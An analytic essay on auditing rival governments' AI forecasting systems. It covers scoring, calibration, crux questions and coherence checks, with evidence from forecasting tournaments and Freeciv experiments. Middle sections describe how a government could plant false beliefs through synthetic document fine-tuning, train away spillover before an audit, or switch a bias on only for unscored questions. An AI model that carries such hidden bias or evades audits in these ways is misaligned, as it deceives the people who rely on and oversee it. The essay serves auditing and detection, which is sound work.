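With *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.95, the stakes can grow by almost 58% a round and the enemy will still reveal itself at the start. At that rate, they grow from 1 to 50 in about nine rounds. If the enemy loses nothing by answering honestly, the stakes can grow by only about 5% a round, and the same increase takes 77 rounds.

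An audit is much closer to the second case. Red loses almost nothing by honestly forecasting a neutral country's interest rate, but the stakes rise enormously when the next question is about war with Blue. Starting small also works only if Blue can detect a betrayal. Blue could use this approach to work up from interest rates to clashes between neutral states, but not to test Red's answers about an attack that Blue will never make.

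Exposing an enemy early may not be in Blue's interest. In Atakan and colleagues' model, an honest adviser deals with a decision maker who may be biased. The adviser prefers not to make the decision maker reveal a bias at the start, because the two can no longer communicate once it is revealed, and the adviser does better with a biased partner who usually behaves well. If the possible bias is small, the best arrangement reverses, so that the stakes start large and shrink. Rival governments may likewise prefer a partly honest exchange to none.

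### Hiding which questions count

The odds stayed at 6 to 1 because the example assumed that a biased system could keep its scored answers clean. It could not do so if it had no way to tell which answers would be scored. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how far a system's behaviour in a test can differ from its behaviour in use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

Here *V* is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour between the test and real use. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the system can learn about whether it is in a test. The formula treats the two settings as equally likely beforehand and uses natural logarithms. If the system can learn nothing, *I* is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both settings. If it sees a cue that is right 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02 and *V* can be at most 0.20. If the cue is right 90% of the time, *V* can be as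 high as 0.86, so the limit rules out very little.

In an audit, the subject of a question indicates whether the answer will be scored. The vetoes leave a pool of questions about other countries, so a question about Red firing on Blue almost certainly won't be scored. Red's government can train the system to exaggerate on that subject alone, without the system ever having to recognise a test.

Secrecy does help among questions that the sides could settle. In the earlier spot checks on ten of 100 sites, the system's record on the ten is good evidence about the other 90, because it could not tell which sites would be checked when it made its forecasts. Blue could try to extend this to unscorable questions by making them look scorable, for example by telling the system that the attack has already happened and that the result will be public tomorrow. This works only if the system believes the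 story, which a capable system with access to the news probably won't.

### Measuring how alike the questions are

Even if Red's system can recognise the unscorable questions, Blue might argue that they are so similar to the scored ones that errors should be similar too. Machine-learning researchers face this problem when, for example, they train a spam filter on one group's email and give it to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that applies here if "source" means the scored questions and "target" the unscored ones. For a yes-or-no rule *h* from some class of rules *H*,

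target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*D* + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling error when the sides estimate *D* from a limited number of questions.

*D* is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in *H*, between how often the two rules disagree on source questions and how often they disagree on target questions. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*, the rule in *H* for which that sum is lowest. The bound then follows in three steps.

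1. On the target, the error of *h* is at most its disagreement with *h*\* plus the target error of *h*\*.
2. The disagreement between *h* and *h*\* on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½*D*.
3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of *h* plus the source error of *h*\*.

Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of *h*\* make up λ.

Blue can estimate *D* without knowing any outcomes by training a classifier to sort questions into scored and unscored. If the best classifier of the right kind is correct 60% of the time on an even mix, ½*D* is about 0.2. A system with a 10% error on scored questions then has an error of at most 30% plus λ on the others. If the classifier is always right, ½*D* is 1 and the bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. A classifier could easily separate questions about neutral elections from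 questions about a war between Red and Blue.

Blue can't measure λ this way, because λ includes the error on questions whose answers nobody knows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some target questions with known answers. Suppose neutral states fire back in 90% of border clashes. Nuclear-armed rivals might do the same, or they might hold back for fear of escalation. Both possibilities fit every scored outcome, so no amount of scoring can show which one Red's system should have learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as an impossibility result: when two problems give identical source observations but need different target predictions, source data alone can't guarantee a low target error on both.

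Changing the class of rules doesn't solve the problem. If *H* contains only simple rules that treat all clashes alike, *D* may be small, but λ could be large because one simple rule may not suit both kinds of clash. If *H* is rich enough to treat rivals differently, as it is with a large neural network, some rule in it may do well on both kinds. But two rules in *H* can then agree on every scored question and disagree on every unscored one, which makes ½*D* equal to 1.

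Ben-David and colleagues' bound is for yes-or-no answers and changes form when error is measured differently, so an audit of probabilities would need its own version. In that version, λ would still depend on outcomes that Blue doesn't have.

### Leaks from a shared model

An AI system normally uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so training it to exaggerate retaliation might also distort its forecasts of clashes between other states. Researchers have begun to test language models for this kind of spillover. The more the bias affects answers to scored questions, the more the spillover would help Blue.

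The direct test with 196 independent events, each with a probability near 0.5, passes an unbiased system 95% of the time. The table uses the same starting probabilities as before and the same 10% chance that an incompetent system passes.

| Bias that leaks onto scored questions | Chance the biased system passes | Odds of honest to biased after a pass | Chance of selective bias after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
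| 0 | 95% | 6 to 1 | 13.7% |
| 0.02 | 91% | 6.2 to 1 | 13.2% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 8 to 1 | 10.6% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 28 to 1 | 3.2% |

If a dishonest system would exaggerate the probability of retaliation by 0.20, and half of that exaggeration shows up in its scored forecasts, a pass is strong evidence of honesty. If only a tenth shows up, a pass barely changes the odds that the system is honest, and Blue would need about 4,900 scored events to detect the exaggeration reliably.

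Red can also check for spillover before Blue does, by running the same test on its own system with the many past events whose outcomes are known. It can then keep training until the scored answers show no sign of spillover. Or it can leave the weights alone and add an instruction or a second model that takes over when retaliation comes up. Blue might catch this by checking the software and instructions against the frozen version, if Red lets it inspect them. Spillover is therefore better protection against a careless government than against one that expects the audit.

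### Honest mistakes

Even if Red isn't trying to deceive Blue, its system could be wrong about retaliation. An honest mistake isn't designed to avoid the audit. If the system overestimates how readily armed states use force, it will probably make the same mistake about neutral states, and 49 events are enough to detect a bias of 0.20 four times out of five.

Suppose half of the 10% chance of selective bias comes from honest mistakes of this kind and half from deliberate deception, and the audit includes those 49 events. A rival making honest mistakes passes 20% of the time, and a deceptive one passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the total chance of bias is 8.7% instead of 13.7%. About five-sixths of that 8.7% comes from deception, so a good score should make Blue less worried about mistakes but more inclined to suspect a lie if it later finds a bias.

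Some honest mistakes affect only the unscorable questions. Developers can correct a system's errors about elections and interest rates because they eventually learn the answers, but they never learn how a government would have responded to an attack that didn't happen. A system may have learned about nuclear retaliation mostly from novels, wargames and official threats, none of which show what a government would really do, so its errors on that subject could build up without the audit detecting them.

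Santos-Grueiro describes a toy example in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. A second steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third pursues the shortest route and takes a risky shortcut wherever guardrails are scarce. All three can pass every test, although the second has merely learned the wrong cue and the third has a different objective.

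Whether the bias is an honest mistake or was planted still matters for what the two governments do next. Red would want to find an honest mistake in its own system, because it could lead Red into a war it doesn't want. Red might accept extra questions close to the sensitive subject, or run them privately and repair the system. A government that had planted the bias would have reason to refuse the extra questions.

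### Calibration within many groups

The sides could also hold the forecasts they can score to a stricter standard than ordinary calibration, which allows errors in different groups to cancel. Suppose a system gives each of 100 border clashes a 0.3 probability of spreading, and 30 of them spread. The system looks perfectly calibrated. But if 10 of the 50 clashes involving a nuclear-armed state spread, and 20 of the other 50 did, the right probabilities were 0.2 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

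Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group on a long list, at every stated probability. The groups can overlap, so one clash might count under "nuclear-armed", "in Asia" and "during an election year". A standard method is to find a group and a stated probability where the forecasts differ from the observed frequency, move those forecasts to that frequency, and repeat.

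The procedure has to end, because every correction improves the Brier score. If a share *w* of the forecasts is off by *g*, correcting them lowers the average score by *wg*². In the example, moving the nuclear-armed half from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005. The average score can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so if the procedure corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 5% of the forecasts, it ends after at most 2,000 corrections.

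Checking multicalibration takes a lot of events. The earlier plan to test 20 groups needed about 1,870 events. Splitting each group into ten probability ranges makes 200 cells with an average of about nine events each, too few to detect anything but a very large error. The sides would have to use fewer groups or broader ranges.

Multicalibration can make a good record informative about a different mix of cases. Suppose 10% of the scored clashes involve nuclear-armed states, but 80% of the clashes Blue worries about do. If the forecasts are calibrated within both groups, they stay calibrated when the mix changes, provided that clashes in each group turn out the same way as before. Forecasts that are only calibrated overall may not, because errors that cancelled in the old mix may not cancel in the new one.

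Multicalibration can correct a forecast only by comparing it with an observed frequency. A clash between Red and Blue belongs to the group "nuclear-armed", and the system may be calibrated for that group as a whole, but all the outcomes in the group come from other countries. If the sides add a separate group for Red and Blue, it contains no events, so there is no frequency to compare the forecasts with. Multicalibration therefore leaves the system's forecast of Red's retaliation unchanged, whether it is 0.3 or 0.9.

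## Evidence on whether accuracy carries over to unscored questions

Forecasters with good records might usually be right about questions such as retaliation too, although the mathematics does not guarantee it. Someone who keeps predicting elections and border clashes correctly may understand governments better than other people do. Whether skill carries over like this is an empirical question, and the largest relevant test so far tested human forecasters.

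### Human forecasters and long-run risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists gave probabilities for 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were due within a few years, and others asked about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. The people who did best on those 38 did not lean towards one view of the long-run risks, which you might expect them to do if skill carried over. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero and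 none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on the settled questions, but they gave very different probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and specialists gave 9%. An auditor who had only the two groups' accuracy records could not have chosen between those probabilities.

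A null result from 38 questions is weak evidence, though. Even if all 169 people answered every question, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The measure of skill is noisy too. Suppose skill explains 1% of the variation in people's scores on any one question and luck explains the rest. Over 38 independent questions, skill would explain about 28% of the variation in average scores, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.28, or 0.16. The tournament would fail to detect a correlation of that size nearly half the time. Several of the real questions overlapped because they tracked progress in AI, so the set provided less information than 38 independent questions would.

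The better forecasters could have been closer to the truth even if skill had zero correlation with estimates of a risk. If weak forecasters overestimate the risk as often as they underestimate it, greater skill narrows the spread of estimates without changing the average.

The participants were also similar in accuracy, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The result therefore concerns differences among capable forecasters, which is still the comparison an auditor faces once a passing score has mostly ruled out incompetence.

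Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A system could do well on such questions by expecting everything to continue as before, so a good score would be weak evidence of how well it would judge the start of a war.

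The tournament also produced something close to selective bias in people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either side. The paper suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of an embarrassing score fell. But an extreme forecast isn't necessarily wrong, and the cautious majority has done badly on AI so far. Across four measures of AI progress that have settled, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

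So a forecaster can have a strong general record and still err consistently in one direction on one subject. AI forecasters seem to share this bias about AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, in mid-2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and an AI then solved one. Some forecasters think the misses since 2022 are a single correlated failure that may reverse. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well on other subjects, fails for AI. An auditor would have a similar difficulty with any subject where the past is a poor guide.

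### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but there is less evidence on other kinds of question, and it is less favourable. The question about Red's retaliation is conditional. According to Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement, but a year later they still thought AI systems were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

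Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a government what its own decision would cause. Suppose Blue would attack only if Red were already preparing to fire. A forecaster could then correctly say that Red would probably fire after an attack, whether or not the attack provoked it.

Causal questions have checkable answers when someone runs an experiment. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models without internet access predict the results of studies from researchers' registered plans. It concludes that such forecasts are already useful for causal questions, although it can't rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing results. Nobody will run comparable trials on air strikes, so researchers have used a game instead.

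### Replaying history in Freeciv

Freeciv is a free strategy game in which civilisations settle land, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from the same point to observe what would have happened otherwise.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave language models reports on turn 60 of eleven games and asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions about later turns. For nine selected models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings on the game questions and rankings on ForecastBench's real-world questions was 0.63 at 30 turns. It fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and partly recovered to 0.48 at 210, so a real-world record was most informative about short-range questions.

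Lee and colleagues then altered some saved games, either by turning one civilisation into a republic or by adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models' forecasts came slightly closer to the outcome when the models knew about the change. But in a separate check on the republic games, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without the condition and 0.360 with it, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Adding an irrelevant condition left its score almost unchanged, so the word "if" did not cause the drop in accuracy. These were small pilots, but they suggest that a model can adjust its forecast in the right direction and still be badly wrong about the altered world.

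*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether models that forecast well are also good at inferring what others are like. It used 475 Freeciv worlds whose records contain each civilisation's hidden traits, such as how aggressive it is. Eleven models forecast quantities like treasury and army size, ranked civilisations by their traits, and predicted how specific changes to a game would alter its course. In the table, higher is better, and a score of zero means the model did no better than extending the trend (for quantities), guessing (for traits and the direction of effects) or predicting no effect (for the size of effects).

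| Forecaster | Quantities | Hidden traits | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

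GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities but no better than chance at telling which civilisations were aggressive. Across all eleven, the correlation between those two skills, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.07, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. Models that forecast quantities better also tended to be better at predicting the size of interventions' effects, with a correlation of 0.71. But every model scored below zero on effect sizes, so an auditor who picked the best forecaster would have picked a model that predicted effects relatively well but still less accurately than assuming no change.

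Most of these errors were overreactions. When a model predicted the direction of an effect correctly, it often predicted more than twice the actual change, and many models moved their forecasts about as much for a trivial edit as for a substantive one. If the same happens outside the game, a system asked what would follow from an attack on a radar could exaggerate the effects without anyone intending it to.

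GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with a manual, which suggests that models mostly lacked knowledge of how the game works. The manual combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds, but there is no comparable collection of past wars between nuclear powers.

Freeciv is only a rough stand-in for international politics. Lee and colleagues warn that its computer players follow fixed rules, so skill in the game may not transfer to opponents who adapt. Still, the overall scores in Li and colleagues' experiment correlate with real-world forecasting leaderboards at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covered only four to six models.

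### When better models do worse

Yes-or-no questions can hide a weakness in long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) instead asked models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities such as the size of a treasury at a given turn. Their scoring rule in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it heavily penalizes a forecast whose upper range is absurdly high.

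In Freeciv, more capable models made more accurate forecasts 30 turns ahead, with a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns ahead, more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.42, but they still did better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45. An auditor who used only yes-or-no questions would have ranked the models in the wrong order for this task.

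The cause seems to be fast growth that later ends. Capable models detect the growth and extend it too confidently. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 in series that grew linearly and then crashed. In records of 1,339 American measles seasons, it similarly reversed, from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

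The models often had the relevant knowledge. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes in the test, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling models which country's Covid-19 figures they were looking at removed the problem for Covid-19, but naming the subject did not help with hyperinflation.

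Military crises can escalate quickly and then stop. A system might pass an audit of several hundred yes-or-no questions and still greatly overestimate how far an escalation would go. The two sides could test for this by adding questions about quantities, such as how many refugees will cross a neutral border by a certain date, and scoring the whole range of the forecast.

### How far a planted belief spreads

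All these errors were unintentional. A government that wants its system to be wrong about retaliation has to introduce the error deliberately, and researchers have a method for doing that called synthetic document fine-tuning.

1. The trainer writes a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true.
2. A language model writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and scientific papers.
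3. The trainer continues training the target model on these documents, usually mixed with ordinary web text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually behaved as if the claim were true. A planted error about gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Most planted beliefs also persisted when the model was told to reason from first principles and after four rounds of argument with another model.

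Training was less effective at planting claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Training was most effective at planting plausible claims about recent events. Slocum and colleagues trained detectors on a smaller model's internal activity to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. The detectors caught most falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. A claim that Red's leaders secretly decided last year to answer any strike would resemble these claims about recent events much more than a false law of physics.

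Whether a planted belief affects forecasts on scorable questions probably depends on what the belief implies. A system that believes states under attack nearly always fire back should also raise its forecasts of retaliation in clashes between neutral states, which the audit can score. A careful government would therefore plant a narrower belief, such as that Red has secret orders to fire back, which gives the system no reason to change its forecasts for other states.

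In the same experiments, models trained without precautions also brought up the planted claim when answering questions that had no logical connection to it. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding 40,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 synthetic documents and marking the synthetic ones with a tag.

### Traces inside the model

A planted belief may be detectable in a model's internal activity even if it doesn't show in the model's answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after narrow finetuning. The researchers fed both versions of each model thousands of texts unrelated to the finetuning and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They then added this difference to the finetuned model's activity while it wrote.

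The output often revealed the nature of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced a line about "cozy cat coffee". An AI investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

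A rival could prevent much of this by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Doing so removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended belief less well. The method also requires both the original and the trained network, and Red would be unlikely to give Blue the original version of a model it had secretly altered.

### Beliefs that switch on and off

A government may be able to give its system the false belief temporarily, by putting it in the system's instructions. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat any claim inside a special tag in their instructions as something they already knew. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false claim without mentioning that the claim came from its instructions 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100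 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

The training data included ordinary requests with no tag, or with an unrelated claim, to keep the model's behavior otherwise unchanged. A tool that reads words out of a model's internal activity showed little sign that the trained model represented the tagged claims as false. However, when a user pushed back, models trained this way gave up the claim more often than models with a permanently planted belief did.

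Red could choose to fill the tag only when a question concerned Red and Blue. The scored forecasts might not reveal this, so Blue would have to catch it by inspecting the instructions, as with any added instruction.

A permanently planted belief did make models less accurate on other questions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names, including invented ones such as the Ondari River, belonged to real or fictional things. Models with one planted fact had become much worse at telling the difference, while the tagged models kept most of this ability. The first group's results on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had not measurably changed, so general scores can miss this kind of spillover.

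Cruder instructions seem to affect answers to other questions more. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that if you tell an AI forecaster to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast, it raises its estimates on every question about AI. An audit could detect that if some of its questions were about AI.

It may also be unclear whether a system that repeats a planted claim is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may be honest. Even a perfect lie detector could therefore pass a system that repeats a false claim its government led it to believe.

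### The missing experiment

No study appears to have planted a strategic belief in a model and then measured the effect on its forecasts of real events. The planted-belief studies graded whether answers fit the false claim, but did not score probabilities. Most of the planted claims were also about isolated facts, whereas a belief about a rival's resolve may depend on many other beliefs.

The experiment would take less time and fewer questions than an audit. A researcher would keep one copy of a model unchanged, plant the belief about retaliation in another, and ask both the same questions about neutral countries. The researcher would not have to wait for outcomes, because any difference between the copies' answers would come from the planting, apart from random variation between runs. If that difference had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, about 200 questions would be enough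 to detect an average shift of 0.02. Blue would need about 4,900 to detect the same shift, because it can compare Red's forecasts only with what happens.

The researcher should then train the altered copy to give its original answers on the scored questions, as a government expecting an audit would. If the planted belief about retaliation weakened as the scored answers recovered, it would be hard to plant a false belief while keeping the forecasts honest. If the belief did not weaken, a clean record would not protect Blue against a government that had prepared for the audit.

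## Using checkable questions to test answers that cannot be scored

Nobody can score Red's forecast that Red would fire back, but a system that believes this forecast should also assign some other events a higher probability than a system that doubts Red's resolve would. News should change its answer in ways it can state in advance. Blue can ask about these other events, check the answers for consistency, and track them over time.

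### Crux questions

A crux question is a scorable question whose outcome should change the answer to an unscorable one. Let *H* be the claim that Red would fire back if Blue destroyed one of its radars. A possible crux, *C*, is that the next neutral state to lose a radar or border post to a neighbour's attack fires back within a week. Neither Red nor Blue controls *C*, and both can observe it. (If no such attack comes before the deadline, the sides drop the question.)

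The sides could find and use cruxes as follows.

1. Each side proposes candidates that satisfy the rules for the pool.
2. For every candidate, each system states *P*(*H*), *P*(*C*), *P*(*H* | *C*), which is the probability of *H* if *C* happens, and *P*(*H* | not *C*).
3. The sides keep the most valuable candidates and seal the answers.
4. When *C* settles, they add the result to the archive, and nothing else, and ask each system about *H* again.

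Suppose the systems answer like this:

| Probability of | Red's system | Blue's system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *H*, now | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| *H*, if *C* happens | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *H*, if *C* does not happen | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to value a crux is to ask how much it should teach a single system. A system that honestly forecasts *p* expects a logarithmic penalty of

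*h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Learning *C* should lower its penalty on *H* by an average of

*h*(*P*(*H*)) − *P*(*C*) × *h*(*P*(*H* | *C*)) − (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *h*(*P*(*H* | not *C*)).

Learning *H* itself would remove the whole penalty, *h*(*P*(*H*)), so dividing the crux's value by this penalty gives its value as a share of a perfect answer's. In this example, *C* is worth 14% of a perfect answer to Red's system and 6% to Blue's.

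A crux can also narrow the gap between the two systems' forecasts of *H*, here from 0.60 to 0.50 whether or not *C* happens. The gap narrows only because the systems disagree about *C*. Each system's current forecast of *H* must equal the average of the forecasts it would make if *C* did or didn't happen, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. If both systems gave *C* the same probability, they would both expect the gap to stay the same on average, unless the outcome could reverse which system gives *H* the higher probability. Blue can therefore start its search with the scorable questions on which the two systems already disagree.

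A single crux is weak evidence about which system is right. If *C* happens, the odds in favour of Red's system over Blue's only double, because Red's system gave *C* twice the probability that Blue's did. But the crux also commits each system to an answer. If *C* doesn't happen and Red's system still puts *H* at 0.90, it has contradicted its earlier answer of 0.70 for that case, and Blue knows that at least one of the two answers was not what the system believed.

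Red's government can avoid this by training the system to answer 0.90 for *H* whether or not *C* happens, and to do the same for every other candidate. No outcome would then require the system to change its answer, and nobody can score the conditional answers because nobody will observe *H*. The narrow planted belief described earlier, that Red has secret orders to fire back, would have this effect by itself because it makes other countries' clashes irrelevant. Blue would at least learn that Red's system treats nothing observable as evidence about Red's resolve, which would be strange for a good forecaster.

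### A search for cruxes about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this method on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover) by 2100, which also can't be scored in time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about the risk and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

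The concerned participants' median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion accounted for little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR (then ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

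At least half of each group found a question at least 5–10% as informative to them as the true answer would be. The institute illustrates this with two hypothetical participants, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening. The first gives catastrophe a probability of 25%, which would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The second starts at 1%, which would rise to 3.37% if the crux happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. By the formula above, the first crux is 5% as informative as the true answer, and the second is 9% as informative.

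These effects are small, but the institute points out that small effects are likely when the disagreement is large. If a single question could settle it, people who took each other seriously would probably disagree less already. Better questions may exist, and several cruxes together could narrow the gap more than one does. How much more is unclear, because the project didn't ask how the cruxes were related. Twenty cruxes that would each close 5% of the gap on their own would not close all of it together if they tended to have the same answer.

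The concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about how research on controlling AI would go, whereas the sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies or AI systems that seek power harmfully would appear. Popular topics of debate, such as AI's near-term economic effects, made weak cruxes. One strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rival governments couldn't use an equivalent question about their own AI systems, because each government controls what its system will say next year.

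For an audit, the most worrying result is that expectations about events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement. The two groups differed by a factor of more than 150 on the long-run question, and the institute attributes much of this gap to assumptions that no near-term event would test, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. If two AI systems' starting assumptions about war differed as much, they could agree on nearly every scorable question and still disagree about retaliation. A government with something to hide would also try to avoid the cruxes that this project's participants were trying to find.

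### Clusters and conditional trees

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes asking several cruxes at once, since one usually provides little evidence. Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, had earlier suggested question clusters, groups of early signs of one distant outcome. Experts choose signs that correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with each other. To see why the second condition matters, suppose that each of three signs is twice as likely if *H* is true as if it is false. Seeing all three multiplies the odds of *H* by eight if the signs are otherwise independent, but only by two if they always occur together.

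A conditional tree puts the questions in order, so that each answer changes the forecasts that follow. In an example from Karger and colleagues, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. The second is whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, which has a probability of 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. The tree ends with the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, which ranges from 1% to 20% across the four branches.

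The paper suggests judging a split by asking a panel of good forecasters for probabilities on both sides of it. If *X* is the later event and *A* the answer to the split, then

Evidence Ratio = |mean of *P*(*X* | *A*) − mean of *P*(*X* | not *A*)| / (ε + average spread).

The average spread is the standard deviation of the panel's forecasts, averaged over the two sides, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the panel's forecasts of economic growth had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on each side, the programming split would have a ratio of about 35/10, or 3.5. A tree that began with the winner of the 2030 World Series would have a ratio near zero, because the growth forecast is 15% whoever wins.

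The ratio is higher when the panel agrees on what a split means, but the panel can be wrong. If all the AI systems on the panel misunderstood escalation in the same way, they could give a misleading split a very high ratio. Auditors must also trade off how informative an event is against how likely it is. Karger and colleagues observe that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction but has a probability below 0.00001, while a deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely change the risk. A four-month audit needs events more like the skirmish.

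A tree about retaliation could begin with a border war between neutral states, continue with whether outside powers mobilise, and end with whether Red would fire on Blue. The sides can score the earlier splits, but not the last one. Red's system could forecast every earlier split honestly and bias only the last one.

### Finding contradictions

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Blue can test for coherence as soon as it receives the answers, so the test can include questions that nobody will ever settle.

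For this example, let *H* be the claim that at the end of the year Red's leaders are planning a first strike on Blue, and let *E* be the event that two of Red's neighbours go to war before then. Blue will observe *E* but will never learn whether *H* was true. Red's government wants to look peaceful, and its system reports

*P*(*H*) = 0.02, *P*(*E*) = 0.20 and *P*(*H* | *E*) = 0.30.

These answers can't all be right. The chance that *E* and *H* are both true is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. *H* can't be less likely than *H* and *E* together, so the system's answers imply that *P*(*H*) is at least 0.06. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives a similar example, in which two answers of 0.5 imply a probability of at least 0.25 for a claim assigned 0.1.

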